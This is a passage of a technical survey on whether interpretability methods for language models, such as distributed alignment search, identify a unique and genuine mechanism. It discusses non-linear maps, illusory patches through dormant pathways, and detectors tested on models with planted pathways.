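The idea of the proof is easiest to see with one variable at one layer. Let $h_i$ be the layer's activations on input number $i$. Define an alignment map $\phi$ that turns them into two coordinates, one for the variable and one for everything else:

$$\phi(h_i) = (i,\, i).$$

Both coordinates simply store the number of the input. This is possible because of input-injectivity, since activations that belonged to two inputs could not have a single number. Patching the variable from source $j$ into base $i$ replaces the first coordinate and gives $(j, i)$. If $i$ and $j$ differ, no input produces this combination, so the definition so far does not say which activations it stands for. We can therefore choose them:

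$$\phi^{-1}(j,\, i) = g_{ij},$$

where $g_{ij}$ is a set of activations from which the network gives the algorithm's answer for this base and source. Output-surjectivity guarantees that it exists. Slightly different activations lead to the same answer, so there are uncountably many to choose from, but only countably many pairs of inputs. Each pair can have its own $g_{ij}$, which keeps the map invertible. If $i = j$, the patch changes nothing, and the answer is right by the fifth assumption. The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer.

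Suppose the network that adds three digits gets (1, 2, 3) as the base input and (4, 7, 9) as the source. If the algorithm first computes $a + b$, patching this sum should give 11 + 3 = 14. If it first computes $b + c$, patching that sum should give 1 + 16 = 17. One map translates the patched coordinates into activations that lead to 14, and another into activations that lead to 17. Both maps score 100% on the same network. Each map is a lookup table that already contains its algorithm's answers, so the network only has to distinguish the inputs and be able to produce every output.

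### Perfect scores in untrained models

The theorem shows that such a map exists, but training might not find it. To test this, Sutter and colleagues ran DAS with maps of different complexity. The most complex were reversible neural networks, whose inputs can be recovered exactly from their outputs.

They first used the equality task of Geiger and colleagues, in which a small network compares two pairs of objects. With linear maps, IIA was much lower in the third layer than in the first, as in the original study. With non-linear maps, it was close to 100% in every layer. So the layers that seemed to contain the variables depended on the map. Non-linear maps also reached over 80% IIA in networks with random weights. But for an algorithm whose variable is a copy of the first object, IIA stayed around 50% with every map, probably because even the largest map was too small.

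The second test used the IOI task and Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person mentioned. At the middle layer, non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% in randomly initialized models of every size. The theorem does not cover this result because it assumes that the model can do the task, which these models cannot.

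The complexity of the map was more informative than the score. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A map with eight layers had an IIA close to 100% throughout training, and even before it began. Maps with one or two layers reached that level only later in training. The IIA of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy on the task and came close to 100% only in the fully trained model. This suggests that training makes the variable easier to access, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify preferring the linear map for this reason.

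The original test prompts differed from the training prompts but used the same names. When Sutter and colleagues tested the maps on new names, IIA was low. Testing on new names is a useful check. Changing the prompts similarly showed that the alignments Wu and colleagues found in a random LLaMA model were misleading. We cannot infer from the theorem how often a misleading map would pass the new-name check.

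### Restricting the map to linear functions

A common reply is to allow only linear maps, which blocks the proof because a linear map cannot store a separate answer for every pair of inputs. But this restriction assumes that models encode variables linearly, and if they don't, a linear search can miss variables the model uses. Without the restriction, nobody has a principled way to decide how much complexity to accept for a higher score. Sutter and colleagues call this problem the non-linear representation dilemma.

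The evidence on linear encoding is mixed. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), researchers knew of no pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, but most searches for causal variables use linear maps, which would not find one. The same paper describes small recurrent networks that learn to repeat a sequence of symbols and clearly store it non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. These cases are less of a problem for linear methods, since a circle lies in a plane and a linear map can copy the whole plane.

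Even if models encode every variable linearly, a linear map does not guarantee a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues found their conflicting algorithms using only groups of whole neurons, which is more restrictive than allowing rotations. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that linear maps can connect causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the hypothesised variable. In one agreement task, the subject's gender appeared to control the verb's number. Such imitations were more likely when the map combined a rotation with a further linear step. Plain rotations were too limited to find any meaningful variables in some tasks.

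*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement under interventions does not determine where a network represents each variable.

### Explanations as statistical estimates

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because a standard analysis tested many areas of the brain without correcting for chance results, some areas seemed to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. In the paper's simplest demonstration, a probe trained on a BERT model with random weights predicted better than chance whether sentences from film reviews were positive.

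The proposed remedy is to treat an explanation as an estimate, with stated assumptions and a margin of uncertainty. Researchers would have to specify which explanations they allow, which queries an explanation should answer, and how they measure errors. A query $q$ might be "What does the network output if we replace this activation?" The error of an explanation $e$ is then

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\, D\big(N(q),\, e(q)\big) \,\big],$$

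where $N(q)$ is what the network does, $e(q)$ is what the explanation predicts, $D$ measures the difference, and the average is over the chosen mix of queries. If the queries are interchange interventions and $D$ is 0 for a match and 1 otherwise, IIA equals $1 - L$. An explanation is identifiable if no other allowed explanation has an equally low error.

One way to reduce the ambiguity is to ask more queries, which can rule out explanations with a perfect score but never add new ones. In the adding example, pairs with different values of $c$ separate the sum $a + b$ from the total. The other way is to allow fewer explanations. This is the only option when the alignment map is unrestricted, because such a map can match every interchange intervention. If several explanations remain, the paper recommends reporting all of them.

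The paper also recommends testing explanations against null models, which lack the mechanism in question. To make one, a researcher could give the network random weights, randomise only one block, rotate its activations at random, or use an early checkpoint from training. If the real network scores higher than all 20 random ones, the probability of this by chance is 1 in 21, or just under 5%.

Such a test would have flagged the IOI result of Sutter and colleagues, because random models also scored 100%. It would not settle which explanation of the XOR network is right. That network does compute XOR, so several conflicting explanations could all score better on it than on a random network. The paper acknowledges that beating a null model is a weak requirement. Its framework also lets researchers choose queries that favour their preferred explanation, although readers can see which queries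 they chose.

### Calls to state the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to state the conditions under which a score supports a causal claim. They summarise the problem as "Validation is not identification". For the IOI circuit, the assumptions would be that it contains every route by which the model solves the task, that patching does not activate other routes, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour. Under their proposal, researchers would say whether they are making a causal claim, name the strategy that supports it, and list the assumptions. They would also test at least one assumption, or say what result would count against it, and explain how their conclusions change if the assumptions fail.

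Lin and Liu have limited evidence that researchers don't already state such assumptions. In ten well-known papers, one reader found no section devoted to them, though six papers discussed them in part. A larger audit of 30 papers also found no such section, but the readers saw only abstracts and basic details such as title and year, so they could not have found one in the main text. They counted 19 to 26 papers that used a score as causal support without stating assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. The argument doesn't depend on how common the problem is, because other researchers can test assumptions once they are listed, even though listing them doesn't make an explanation correct.

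*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third study found that both explanations were partly right but not directly comparable, because the studies used different methods. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers can add replications, criticism and negative results to published papers.

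### Whether a unique explanation is necessary

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two models use the same algorithm without having to identify it. They create variants of each model by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm intact. If the two models use the same algorithm, a variant's internal activations should be about as similar to those of the other model as to those of the model it was made from. The test gives a score from 0 to 1.

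Sun and Toneva tried this on networks with six known algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two count its entries. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. For IOI, the average was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier work that found different circuits in the two families. But the families also differ in architecture and training data, which could make their activations less similar even if the algorithm were the same. The method also relies on a circuit that someone has already found, and if that circuit is wrong, the method could produce variants that change the algorithm.

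A more general view is that several explanations can be equally good if they all help people predict and control a model. Méloux and colleagues compare this with classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world in different terms but predict the same results. Physicists can use whichever is more convenient.

The comparison holds only for explanations that, like the two formulations of mechanics, agree on every experiment someone might care about. Two circuits with the same score agree only on the tests behind that score. In the model with two interchangeable heads, the circuits {A} and {A, B} are equally faithful, but only {A, B} correctly predicts that the behaviour will survive removing head A, so anyone who wants to switch the behaviour off needs to know which circuit is right.

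## Interventions that reach the expected answer by a route the model does not use

A patch can produce the expected answer by activating a dormant pathway, which ordinary inputs leave inactive. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that distributed alignment search (DAS) can find such patches in GPT-2. They call this an interpretability illusion.

### The illusion in two numbers

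Suppose the state at some site consists of two numbers, $(p, q)$. The first, $p$, is −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one, but no later layer uses it, so it is causally disconnected. The second, $q$, is dormant, meaning that it is 0 on every natural input but would affect later layers if it changed. The site adds $5q$ to the logit difference between "are" and "is".

For example, a base with a singular subject has state $(-1, 0)$, and a source with a plural subject has state $(1, 0)$. Copying the whole state gives $(1, 0)$, but the site still adds 0 to the logit difference. Copying only $p$ or only $q$ has no effect either.

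Now patch along the diagonal direction $d = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. The two states differ by $(2, 0)$, and the component of this difference along $d$ is $\sqrt{2}$. The patch therefore adds $\sqrt{2}\,d = (1,1)$ to the base:

$$(-1,\,0) + (1,\,1) = (0,\,1).$$

The site now adds 5 to the logit difference. If the rest of the network favours "is" by 2, the patched model favours "are" by 3, which counts as a success under interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). But the model doesn't select verbs this way on natural inputs, because $q$ is never 1 on them. The diagonal patch takes the difference between the two prompts from $p$, where it has no effect, and writes part of it to $q$, where it changes the logit difference.

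Training favours such a direction because patching along $(\cos\varphi, \sin\varphi)$ changes the logit difference by $2\cos\varphi \cdot 5\sin\varphi = 5\sin 2\varphi$, which is largest at 45 degrees. Makelov and colleagues prove more generally that the most effective combination gives the disconnected and dormant directions equal weight. Testing on new sentences would not reveal the problem, because every singular subject has the state $(-1, 0)$ and every plural subject has the state $(1, 0)$.

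Patching along the other diagonal, $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, gives $(0,-1)$ and changes the logit difference by −5. One could therefore also describe this site as containing two variables that both affect the verb but always cancel.

### A learned direction in an MLP layer of GPT-2 small

MLP layers have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, an MLP layer computes 3,072 numbers at each position, then multiplies them by a matrix to get the 768 numbers it adds to the residual stream. The matrix discards at least 2,304 dimensions, so a change confined to those dimensions does not affect the layer's output.

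Makelov and colleagues looked for the variable that records whether the repeated name comes first or second in indirect object identification (IOI). The prompts in each pair differ only in the order of the names, such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and the same text with "John and Mary". The right answer to both prompts is "Mary", but patching only the position from one prompt into the other should make the model answer "John".

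One direction was trained in the MLP at layer 8 and another in the residual stream after that layer, both at the last token. Earlier work had found that this MLP contributes very little to the task. The residual stream carries information about the names' positions at that point, because the S-inhibition heads write it in layers 7 and 8 and the name movers read it from layer 9 on.

The table shows how much each patch lowered the logit difference between the right and the wrong name. A decrease of 100% would bring the average difference to zero, and 200% would reverse it completely. "Part read later" is what remains of each learned direction after removing the part that the MLP's output matrix discards or, in the residual stream, the part that the name movers cannot read.

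| Patch | Decrease in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Part read later | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Part read later | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Copying the whole MLP activation makes the model slightly more confident in the right name, but copying one direction within it removes almost half of the model's preference for that name. Most of this effect depends on the part of the direction that the output matrix discards, although that part does nothing by itself. This part and the rest of the direction are about equally long, as in the two-number example. By contrast, the direction in the residual stream works almost as well without the part that the name movers do not respond to.

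The test prompts used new names, objects and sentence templates, so overfitting does not explain the result. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. Finding such a direction is therefore no evidence that the layer has learned anything about the position of names.

They expect the same problem in any MLP layer that lies between two components communicating through the residual stream. The MLP reads the residual stream, so its activations will change with the variable the two components exchange. Its output matrix can also write in almost any direction, including the one the later component reads. Both conditions hold even if the layer plays no part in the task.

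This may explain why ROME, a method that edits a fact by making a small change to the weights of one MLP layer, works even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues could closely imitate ROME's edits by changing activations along a single direction, but the imitation failed once they removed the disconnected part of that direction.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

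In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) repeated the IOI experiment and found an IIA of about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. They do not question the original measurements, but they dispute that the MLP result is an illusion and that it would have misled a careful researcher.

On the first point, they note that natural activations also vary in directions that the next matrix ignores. A direction that captures how activations differ between prompts will usually include some of this variation, so a large disconnected part is normal, and a method for finding distributed representations should not reject a direction for having one.

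They illustrate this with a toy network from the original paper. Given an input $x$, the network has hidden state $(x, 0, x)$ and output $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. Makelov and colleagues treat $h_3$ as the genuine direction and the sum of $h_1$ and $h_2$ as the illusory one. But $h_3$ also has a part that does not affect the output, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, and a part that does, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching $h_3$ from an input of 5 into an input of 1 raises the output from 1 to 5. Patching with only the second part raises it to 1.8, which is 80% less of an increase, so the genuine direction fails the test.

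The 80% figure depends on leaving the second part at its reduced length of 0.45. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling it to length 1 to increase the discrepancy, but rescaling removes the discrepancy, because the output becomes 5. Rescaling also removes it for the illusory direction, so the rescaled test cannot distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues did rescale in GPT-2, and the effect still fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. The toy example therefore shows that the test does not define an illusion, but it doesn't explain away the IOI result.

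The learned MLP direction changed the answer in only 4.2% of cases, although the model solves the task 91.6% of the time. Wu and colleagues would read this as a failure to find the variable. They also point out that a large relative decrease in the logit difference can be trivial. If the two names have probabilities of 0.505 and 0.495, shifting them to 0.5025 and 0.4975 halves the logit difference without changing the answer.

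But GPT-2 starts from a much larger difference, so a decrease of 46.7% reduces the odds for the right name from more than 30:1 to about 6:1. Several components often contribute to the same answer, and Makelov and colleagues note that three components with effects of this size would together reverse it. A researcher using IIA would not have been misled in this case, but only because the effect was too small to change the answer by itself.

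Wu and colleagues have a better case against a second experiment, in which DAS changed GPT-2 XL's answer to "The Eiffel Tower is in" from "Paris" to "Rome". Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a test can confirm only the algorithm "return the answer of the source prompt", and many directions could do that without representing anything about cities.

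The two groups still disagree about what to call an effect that the network never produces on natural inputs. Wu and colleagues would regard well-supported cases as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP might contain two representations that cancel, but consider this unlikely because it would have to be true of nearly every MLP layer along the way, and because random weights give the same result. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, also treat the label as a matter of interpretation, but propose measuring how far a learned effect exceeds that of whole-state patching.

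Knowing that a direction changes the answer is useful for controlling a model, whatever the route. But for the direction to count as a learned causal variable, the network must also use it on natural inputs, and the experiment with random weights makes this unlikely for the MLP direction. Neither paper measured how often DAS finds such directions in practice.

### States that no natural input produces

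The patched state $(0, 1)$ in the two-number example is off-distribution, meaning no natural input produces it. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines how common such states are and when they matter.

Even simple patches can create states outside the natural ones. Suppose that all natural states lie within a circle of radius 1 centred at the origin. Taking the first coordinate from the state $(1, 0)$ and the second from $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from its centre. Grant and colleagues prove that for any convex region of natural states other than a box aligned with the coordinates, some patch of this kind produces a state outside the region.

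They also compared natural and patched activations in language models for three methods: adding the average difference between two groups of prompts, replacing activations with the output of a sparse autoencoder, and DAS. They measured the gap with the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance the points of one set must move to turn it into the other. For all three methods, natural and patched activations were farther apart than two sets of natural activations.

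Many of these departures are harmless. If the next matrix $W$ maps a change $v$ to zero, then $W(h+v) = Wh$ and the rest of the computation stays the same. The same is true if later layers use only the sign of a number. Copying the value 2 in place of 5 may create a combination that never occurs naturally, but the output is the same because both are positive. Whether a departure matters also depends on the claim. Even when $Wv = 0$, $v$ can change the contributions of individual weights and mislead someone who studies one of them.

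Departures are pernicious if they activate a hidden pathway, as Grant and colleagues show with a small network. The network has three hidden units, each of which outputs 0 unless its input is positive, and it assigns an input to class A if the sum of the units' outputs is above 0. The states for class A are $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$, and those for class B are $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$. Subtracting the class B average from the class A average gives $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. Adding this vector to a class B state should make the network assign it to class A.

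| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A state | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A state | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B state, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches succeed, but the first does so only through unit 3, which is inactive for every natural state. IIA would be 100%.

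Such a pathway can also have effects that don't show up in the experiment. If unit 3 contributes to a third answer, the patch can look correct on all the tested prompts but make the model give that third answer in another context. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. Ruling it out would require testing every possible context.

One possible safeguard is to move a patched state to the nearest mixture of natural class A states. In the example, this gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$ and a sum of 0, so the patch no longer succeeds through unit 3. But the second patched state moves to the same point, so it no longer succeeds through unit 1 either, which the network does use.

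Grant and colleagues instead change how DAS is trained. For each patch, they take natural activations with the variable values that the patched activation is supposed to have and average them to get a target $h^*$. They then add a penalty to the usual loss:

$$L = L_{\text{DAS}} + \varepsilon\left(\tfrac12 \lVert \hat h - h^*\rVert^2 - \tfrac12 \cos(\hat h, h^*)\right),$$

where $\hat h$ is the patched activation and $\varepsilon$ sets the weight of the penalty. In the price task on Alpaca, a small $\varepsilon$ brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering IIA. In a small artificial task, a version of the penalty that acts only on the causal directions reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007. Directions trained with this version also worked better on classes that they had not been trained on.

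The penalty discourages all departures, harmless or not, and even a small departure can activate a hidden pathway. An average of natural states can also be a poor target. In the example above, the average of the two class A states is $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, which the network does not assign to class A. Grant and colleagues say the penalty only reduces the risk, and that they have no general method for telling pernicious departures from harmless ones.

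### Planting hidden pathways in real models

To test such a method, researchers need interventions for which they know whether a hidden pathway was responsible. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) created these by adding pathways to pretrained GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B models. The two tasks were subject–verb agreement and continuing prompts such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". The interventions were patches that replaced the residual stream at the subject or the last token.

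A planted unit sits in an MLP layer two or four layers after the patched site and computes

$$a(x) = \max\big(0,\; u \cdot \tilde x - b\big),$$

where $\tilde x$ is the layer's input at the last token and $u$ is a chosen direction. The threshold $b$ is slightly higher than the largest value of $u \cdot \tilde x$ on any of the benchmark prompts. The unit therefore outputs 0 on all of them, and the model answers as it did before. If a patch pushes $u \cdot \tilde x$ above the threshold, the unit becomes active. For each standard deviation of overshoot, it changes the logit difference by about 3. Each modified model contained 24 such units.

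Liu and Chen then ran every patch twice, once with the planted pathways switched on and once with them off. If the model gave the expected answer only with the pathways on, the patch had succeeded through the wrong mechanism. This label is exact for the planted pathways, but a patch labeled genuine could still rely on a hidden pathway that the model already had.

The pathways came in four types. The first used new units, the second gave extra input to one existing neuron, and the third spread this input over 64 neurons. All three pushed at least one neuron outside its natural range. The fourth, called in-range, spread the input over 128 neurons and kept each within its natural range, so only their combination was unusual.

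### Detecting success through the wrong mechanism

Liu and Chen scored each detector by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine success, with ties counting half. If a detector gives two wrong-mechanism successes scores of 0.9 and 0.4 and two genuine ones 0.6 and 0.1, it orders three of the four pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. A perfect detector scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to give genuine successes the higher scores.

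Distance from natural activations did not reliably identify successes through planted pathways. On the gender task, the distance from the patched activation to the nearest natural one and its distance to a flat surface fitted to nearby natural ones had AUROCs of only 0.21 to 0.46 across all models and types of pathway. Successes through planted pathways were usually closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Grant and colleagues had proposed a test that adds the unnatural part of a patched activation to other prompts and checks whether their output changes. Its AUROC ranged from 0.23 to 0.87 over both tasks.

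Liu and Chen suggest that a small change is enough to activate a planted pathway, while a genuine success often requires a larger one. This is partly because they built the pathways with low thresholds and strong effects. Distance might be a better test for pathways that are harder to activate. Still, the result shows that a patched activation can look natural and produce its answer through a hidden pathway.

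Their own detector examines the layers after the patch. For each MLP neuron at the last token, they record the range of its activations in natural runs that end in the same answer. They then repeat the patch and clamp every later neuron to its range, which means replacing any value outside the range with the nearest limit. If LD is the logit difference in favour of the patched model's answer, the hidden-pathway contribution (HPC) is

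$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\; \text{LD} - \text{LD}_{\text{clamped}}\big)}{\text{median size of LD on natural prompts}}.$$

For example, suppose the logit for "are" is 3 higher than the logit for "is" after a patch, and 1 lower after clamping. If a typical natural logit difference is 4, HPC is (3 + 1)/4 = 1. If a departure has no effect on later layers, HPC is 0. Another version first projects each later layer's activations onto a surface fitted to similar natural activations, which can also remove unusual combinations.

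The table gives the range of average AUROCs across the four models, counting only successful patches.

| Task and pathway | Distance to nearest natural activation | Clamping | Projection and clamping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, first three types | 0.21–0.44 | 0.82–0.94 | 0.82–0.93 |
| Gender, in-range | 0.25–0.46 | 0.39–0.70 | 0.48–0.85 |
| Agreement, first three types | 0.22–0.62 | 0.88–1.00 | 0.87–0.99 |
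| Agreement, in-range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.63–0.94 | 0.75–0.90 |

The high scores for the first three types are weak evidence of how well clamping would work on an unknown pathway. Clamping a new unit to its natural value of 0 switches it off, which is almost the same operation that defines the label. Liu and Chen therefore treat these types as a sanity check.

Clamping mostly fails on the in-range pathways, which are the real test. Its AUROC was between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. Projection raised the AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.85 for both Pythia models and for agreement in Qwen2.5-7B, but it did not help reliably on the gender task in GPT-2 (0.57) or Qwen2.5-7B (0.48). Individual results can also be unstable, as some AUROCs changed by up to 0.21 when Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 experiment on different hardware.

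### How DAS exploits planted pathways

Whole-state patching can activate a hidden pathway only by accident, but training can steer DAS towards one. Liu and Chen trained DAS on the modified models. On the gender task, the planted pathways supplied more than half of the final logit difference in 81 to 100% of DAS's successes with the first three types of pathway, depending on the model and the type. DAS had an alternative to the planted pathways, since directions trained on the unmodified models also changed the pronoun in many cases.

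On agreement, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47 to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. Liu and Chen attribute the low share in GPT-2 to a strong natural signal for number. DAS also used in-range pathways less, and these accounted for 6 to 25% of its successes on the gender task. DAS seems to use a hidden pathway mainly when this is easier than using the model's own mechanism.

In another experiment, they prevented DAS from using the directions most likely to carry the genuine variable, namely the 32 along which natural activations vary most and the one DAS had found in the unmodified model. DAS still changed the pronoun in 8 to 26% of cases with the first three types of pathway, and at least 76% of these successes relied mainly on the planted pathways. All the patched sites were in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues recommend searching. Patching there avoids pathways that start inside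 an unused MLP layer, but not pathways in later layers.

On the gender task in GPT-2, penalizing unnatural activations in the later layers reduced the share of DAS successes that relied mainly on planted pathways from almost 100% to under 5%. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. For restricted DAS, the penalty lowered the number of successes, but at least 92% of the remaining successes still relied on the planted pathways.

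### Looking for hidden pathways in unmodified models

The planted pathways show what DAS does when an easy shortcut exists, but not whether real models contain such shortcuts. Liu and Chen therefore applied the clamping test to the unmodified models. They flagged a success if its HPC was above 1, meaning clamping removed more than a typical natural logit difference. With whole-state patching, average differences and ordinary DAS, they flagged at most 0.8% of successes in any model and task.

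Restricted DAS was the more demanding test. The table shows the results when only the direction of greatest natural variation and the direction found by ordinary DAS were excluded.

| Model | Task | Success rate | Successes | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | Gender | 30.4% | 780 | 0 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Agreement | 32.7% | 841 | 0 |
| Pythia-6.9B | IOI | 23.8% | 611 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gender | 2.8% | 71 | 10 |
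| Qwen2.5-7B | Agreement | 6.0% | 154 | 49 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | IOI | 8.0% | 206 | 0 |

Restricted DAS succeeded often in Pythia-6.9B, but the test flagged none of its 2,232 successes. The simplest explanation is that the model also encodes these variables along directions other than the two excluded ones. Success after excluding the obvious directions is therefore not by itself a sign of an illusion.

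In Qwen2.5-7B, the test flagged about 30% of the successes on agreement, all of them at the last token after layer 20. It flagged no whole-state patches at that site, and only 2 of the 808 successes from ordinary DAS. The flagged patches drive normally active neurons outside their usual range and leave the activation at the site unusually far from natural activations. They resemble the planted cases, but nobody can switch off an unknown pathway to confirm that it produced the answer. Clamping could also exaggerate the effect if later layers react to the clamping itself.

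The absence of flagged cases elsewhere is evidence only against pathways that the test can detect. In the modified models, the same threshold flagged 80 to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes for the first three types of pathway, but at most 2.6% for in-range pathways. The test also clamps only MLP neurons at the last token, so it would miss a hidden pathway that runs through attention or another position.

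## Reference effects measured in the model itself

A trained direction can change a model's answer by a route that the model does not normally use, so researchers need to know how much of the change the model would have produced without the training. Whole-state patching estimates this by copying everything at a site from the source run into the base run, without training anything. Its effect is therefore what the model itself passes on through that site for those two prompts. Tanyel and Ayvaz propose this effect as the standard for every learned intervention. It is a weaker standard than a reference response, because the same model produces both the result and the standard, but researchers can measure it at any site with a few extra runs.

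### Why copying a complete layer gives the total effect

At some sites, the architecture determines the size of the whole-state effect. Suppose a researcher replaces the residual stream after layer 10 at every position with its values from the source run. Layer 11's output depends only on these vectors, its own weights, and information about the positions, which is the same in both runs if the prompts have the same length. Layer 11 and every later layer therefore compute exactly what they computed in the source run. The model produces the source run's logits, so the patch has the total effect, $T$. Patching the readout, the last layer's output at the final position, also has the total effect.

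Copying a single position in a middle layer leaves information from the base prompt at the other positions. Tanyel and Ayvaz illustrate this with a film review that has "sweet" and "cherished" in one prompt and negative words in the other. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying either word alone at layer 2 moved the answer about half as far as copying the whole layer. The effect can also exceed the total effect, $T$. In Pythia-410m, copying both words at layer 14 or 15 gave about 120% of $T$, so a mixture of the two runs moved the answer further than the source prompt did. At such a site, the standard is the measured whole-state effect, $G$, rather than $T$.

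### How a part can have a larger effect than the whole

Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the source and base activations at a site, and let the gradient $w$ list how fast the logit difference changes as each number in the activation increases. To first order, copying the whole state changes the logit difference by $w \cdot \Delta$. A patch along one direction $d$ of length 1, as in distributed alignment search (DAS), moves the state by $(d \cdot \Delta)\,d$, so its effect is

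$$e(d) \approx (w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta).$$

For any set of perpendicular directions that covers the whole space, these effects add up to $w \cdot \Delta$.

Take $w = (3, -1)$ and $\Delta = (1, 1)$. Copying the whole state changes the output by $3 - 1 = 2$. Copying only the first coordinate changes it by 3, and copying only the second changes it by −1. The first coordinate has a larger effect than the whole state because copying the second moves the output in the opposite direction.

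The second coordinate's contribution of −1 depends on how one divides the state, so it need not mean that this coordinate carries a mechanism that opposes the answer. Patching the first coordinate adds $(1, 0)$, which is the sum of $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, -0.5)$. The first part is half the real difference between the runs and contributes 1. The second part contributes 2, although the runs do not differ along $(1, -1)$. Patching the second coordinate also adds $(0.5, 0.5)$, but it moves the state by the same amount in the opposite direction along $(1, -1)$, so its contribution is $1 - 2 = -1$. If a researcher instead divides the state along $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, the parts contribute 2 and 0, and neither opposes the answer.

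For a single pair of prompts, the largest first-order effect of any direction is

$$\tfrac12\big(w \cdot \Delta + \lVert w \rVert\, \lVert \Delta \rVert\big),$$

which is 3.24 in the example. The best direction lies halfway between $w$ and $\Delta$. Standard DAS uses the cross-entropy loss, which favours larger effects, so training tends to select a direction with a larger effect than the whole state has.

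### The same search with different targets

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, on tasks that included grammar, sentiment, facts about cities and indirect object identification (IOI). They used DAS to find one direction at the readout, where $G$ equals $T$. Training with each loss started from the same random directions.

| Training loss | Effect of the learned direction |
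|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.64 to 3.00 times $T$ (medians of the models) |
| Divergence from the source run's probabilities | 0.91 to 1.06 times $T$ (medians of the models) |
| Squared difference from $T$ | typically within 3% of $T$ |

With cross-entropy, the effect was significantly above $T$ in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model. The comparison shows that the size of a learned effect depends heavily on the loss, so a larger effect is not by itself stronger evidence about the model. The last row is not evidence that squared error finds a better direction, because the researchers trained that direction to match $T$.

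The geometry also predicts how large the excess can be. If all pairs share the same gradient direction, the largest possible effect is $\tfrac12(1 + 1/\cos\theta)$ times the whole-state effect, where $\theta$ is the angle between the gradient and the average change in the state. On tasks with only two possible answers, the median angle was 79.7 degrees, which gives a factor of 3.3. In the thirteen models where this calculation applies, the angle predicted the maximum before any training, with a median error of 2 to 6% depending on the model. When the gradient differs between pairs, a single direction may not match the whole-state effect. In IOI with twenty different names, even the best single direction had a smaller effect than the whole state in every model.

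Another possible explanation was that the prompts in a pair differed in a second feature that pushed the answer in the opposite direction and made $G$ too small. In the original agreement tasks, for example, the subject changed from "minister" to "senators", which changed both the noun and its number. Tanyel and Ayvaz made new pairs that changed only the number, and DAS still exceeded $T$ in all 84 cases.

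In six smaller models, DAS trained with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 combinations of layer and part of the sentence. The excess was usually modest, with a median of 0.14 times $T$, but it was sometimes much larger. At the verb of the film review in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching the whole state moved the answer by 0.09 times $T$, while patching only the DAS direction moved it by 0.86 times $T$.

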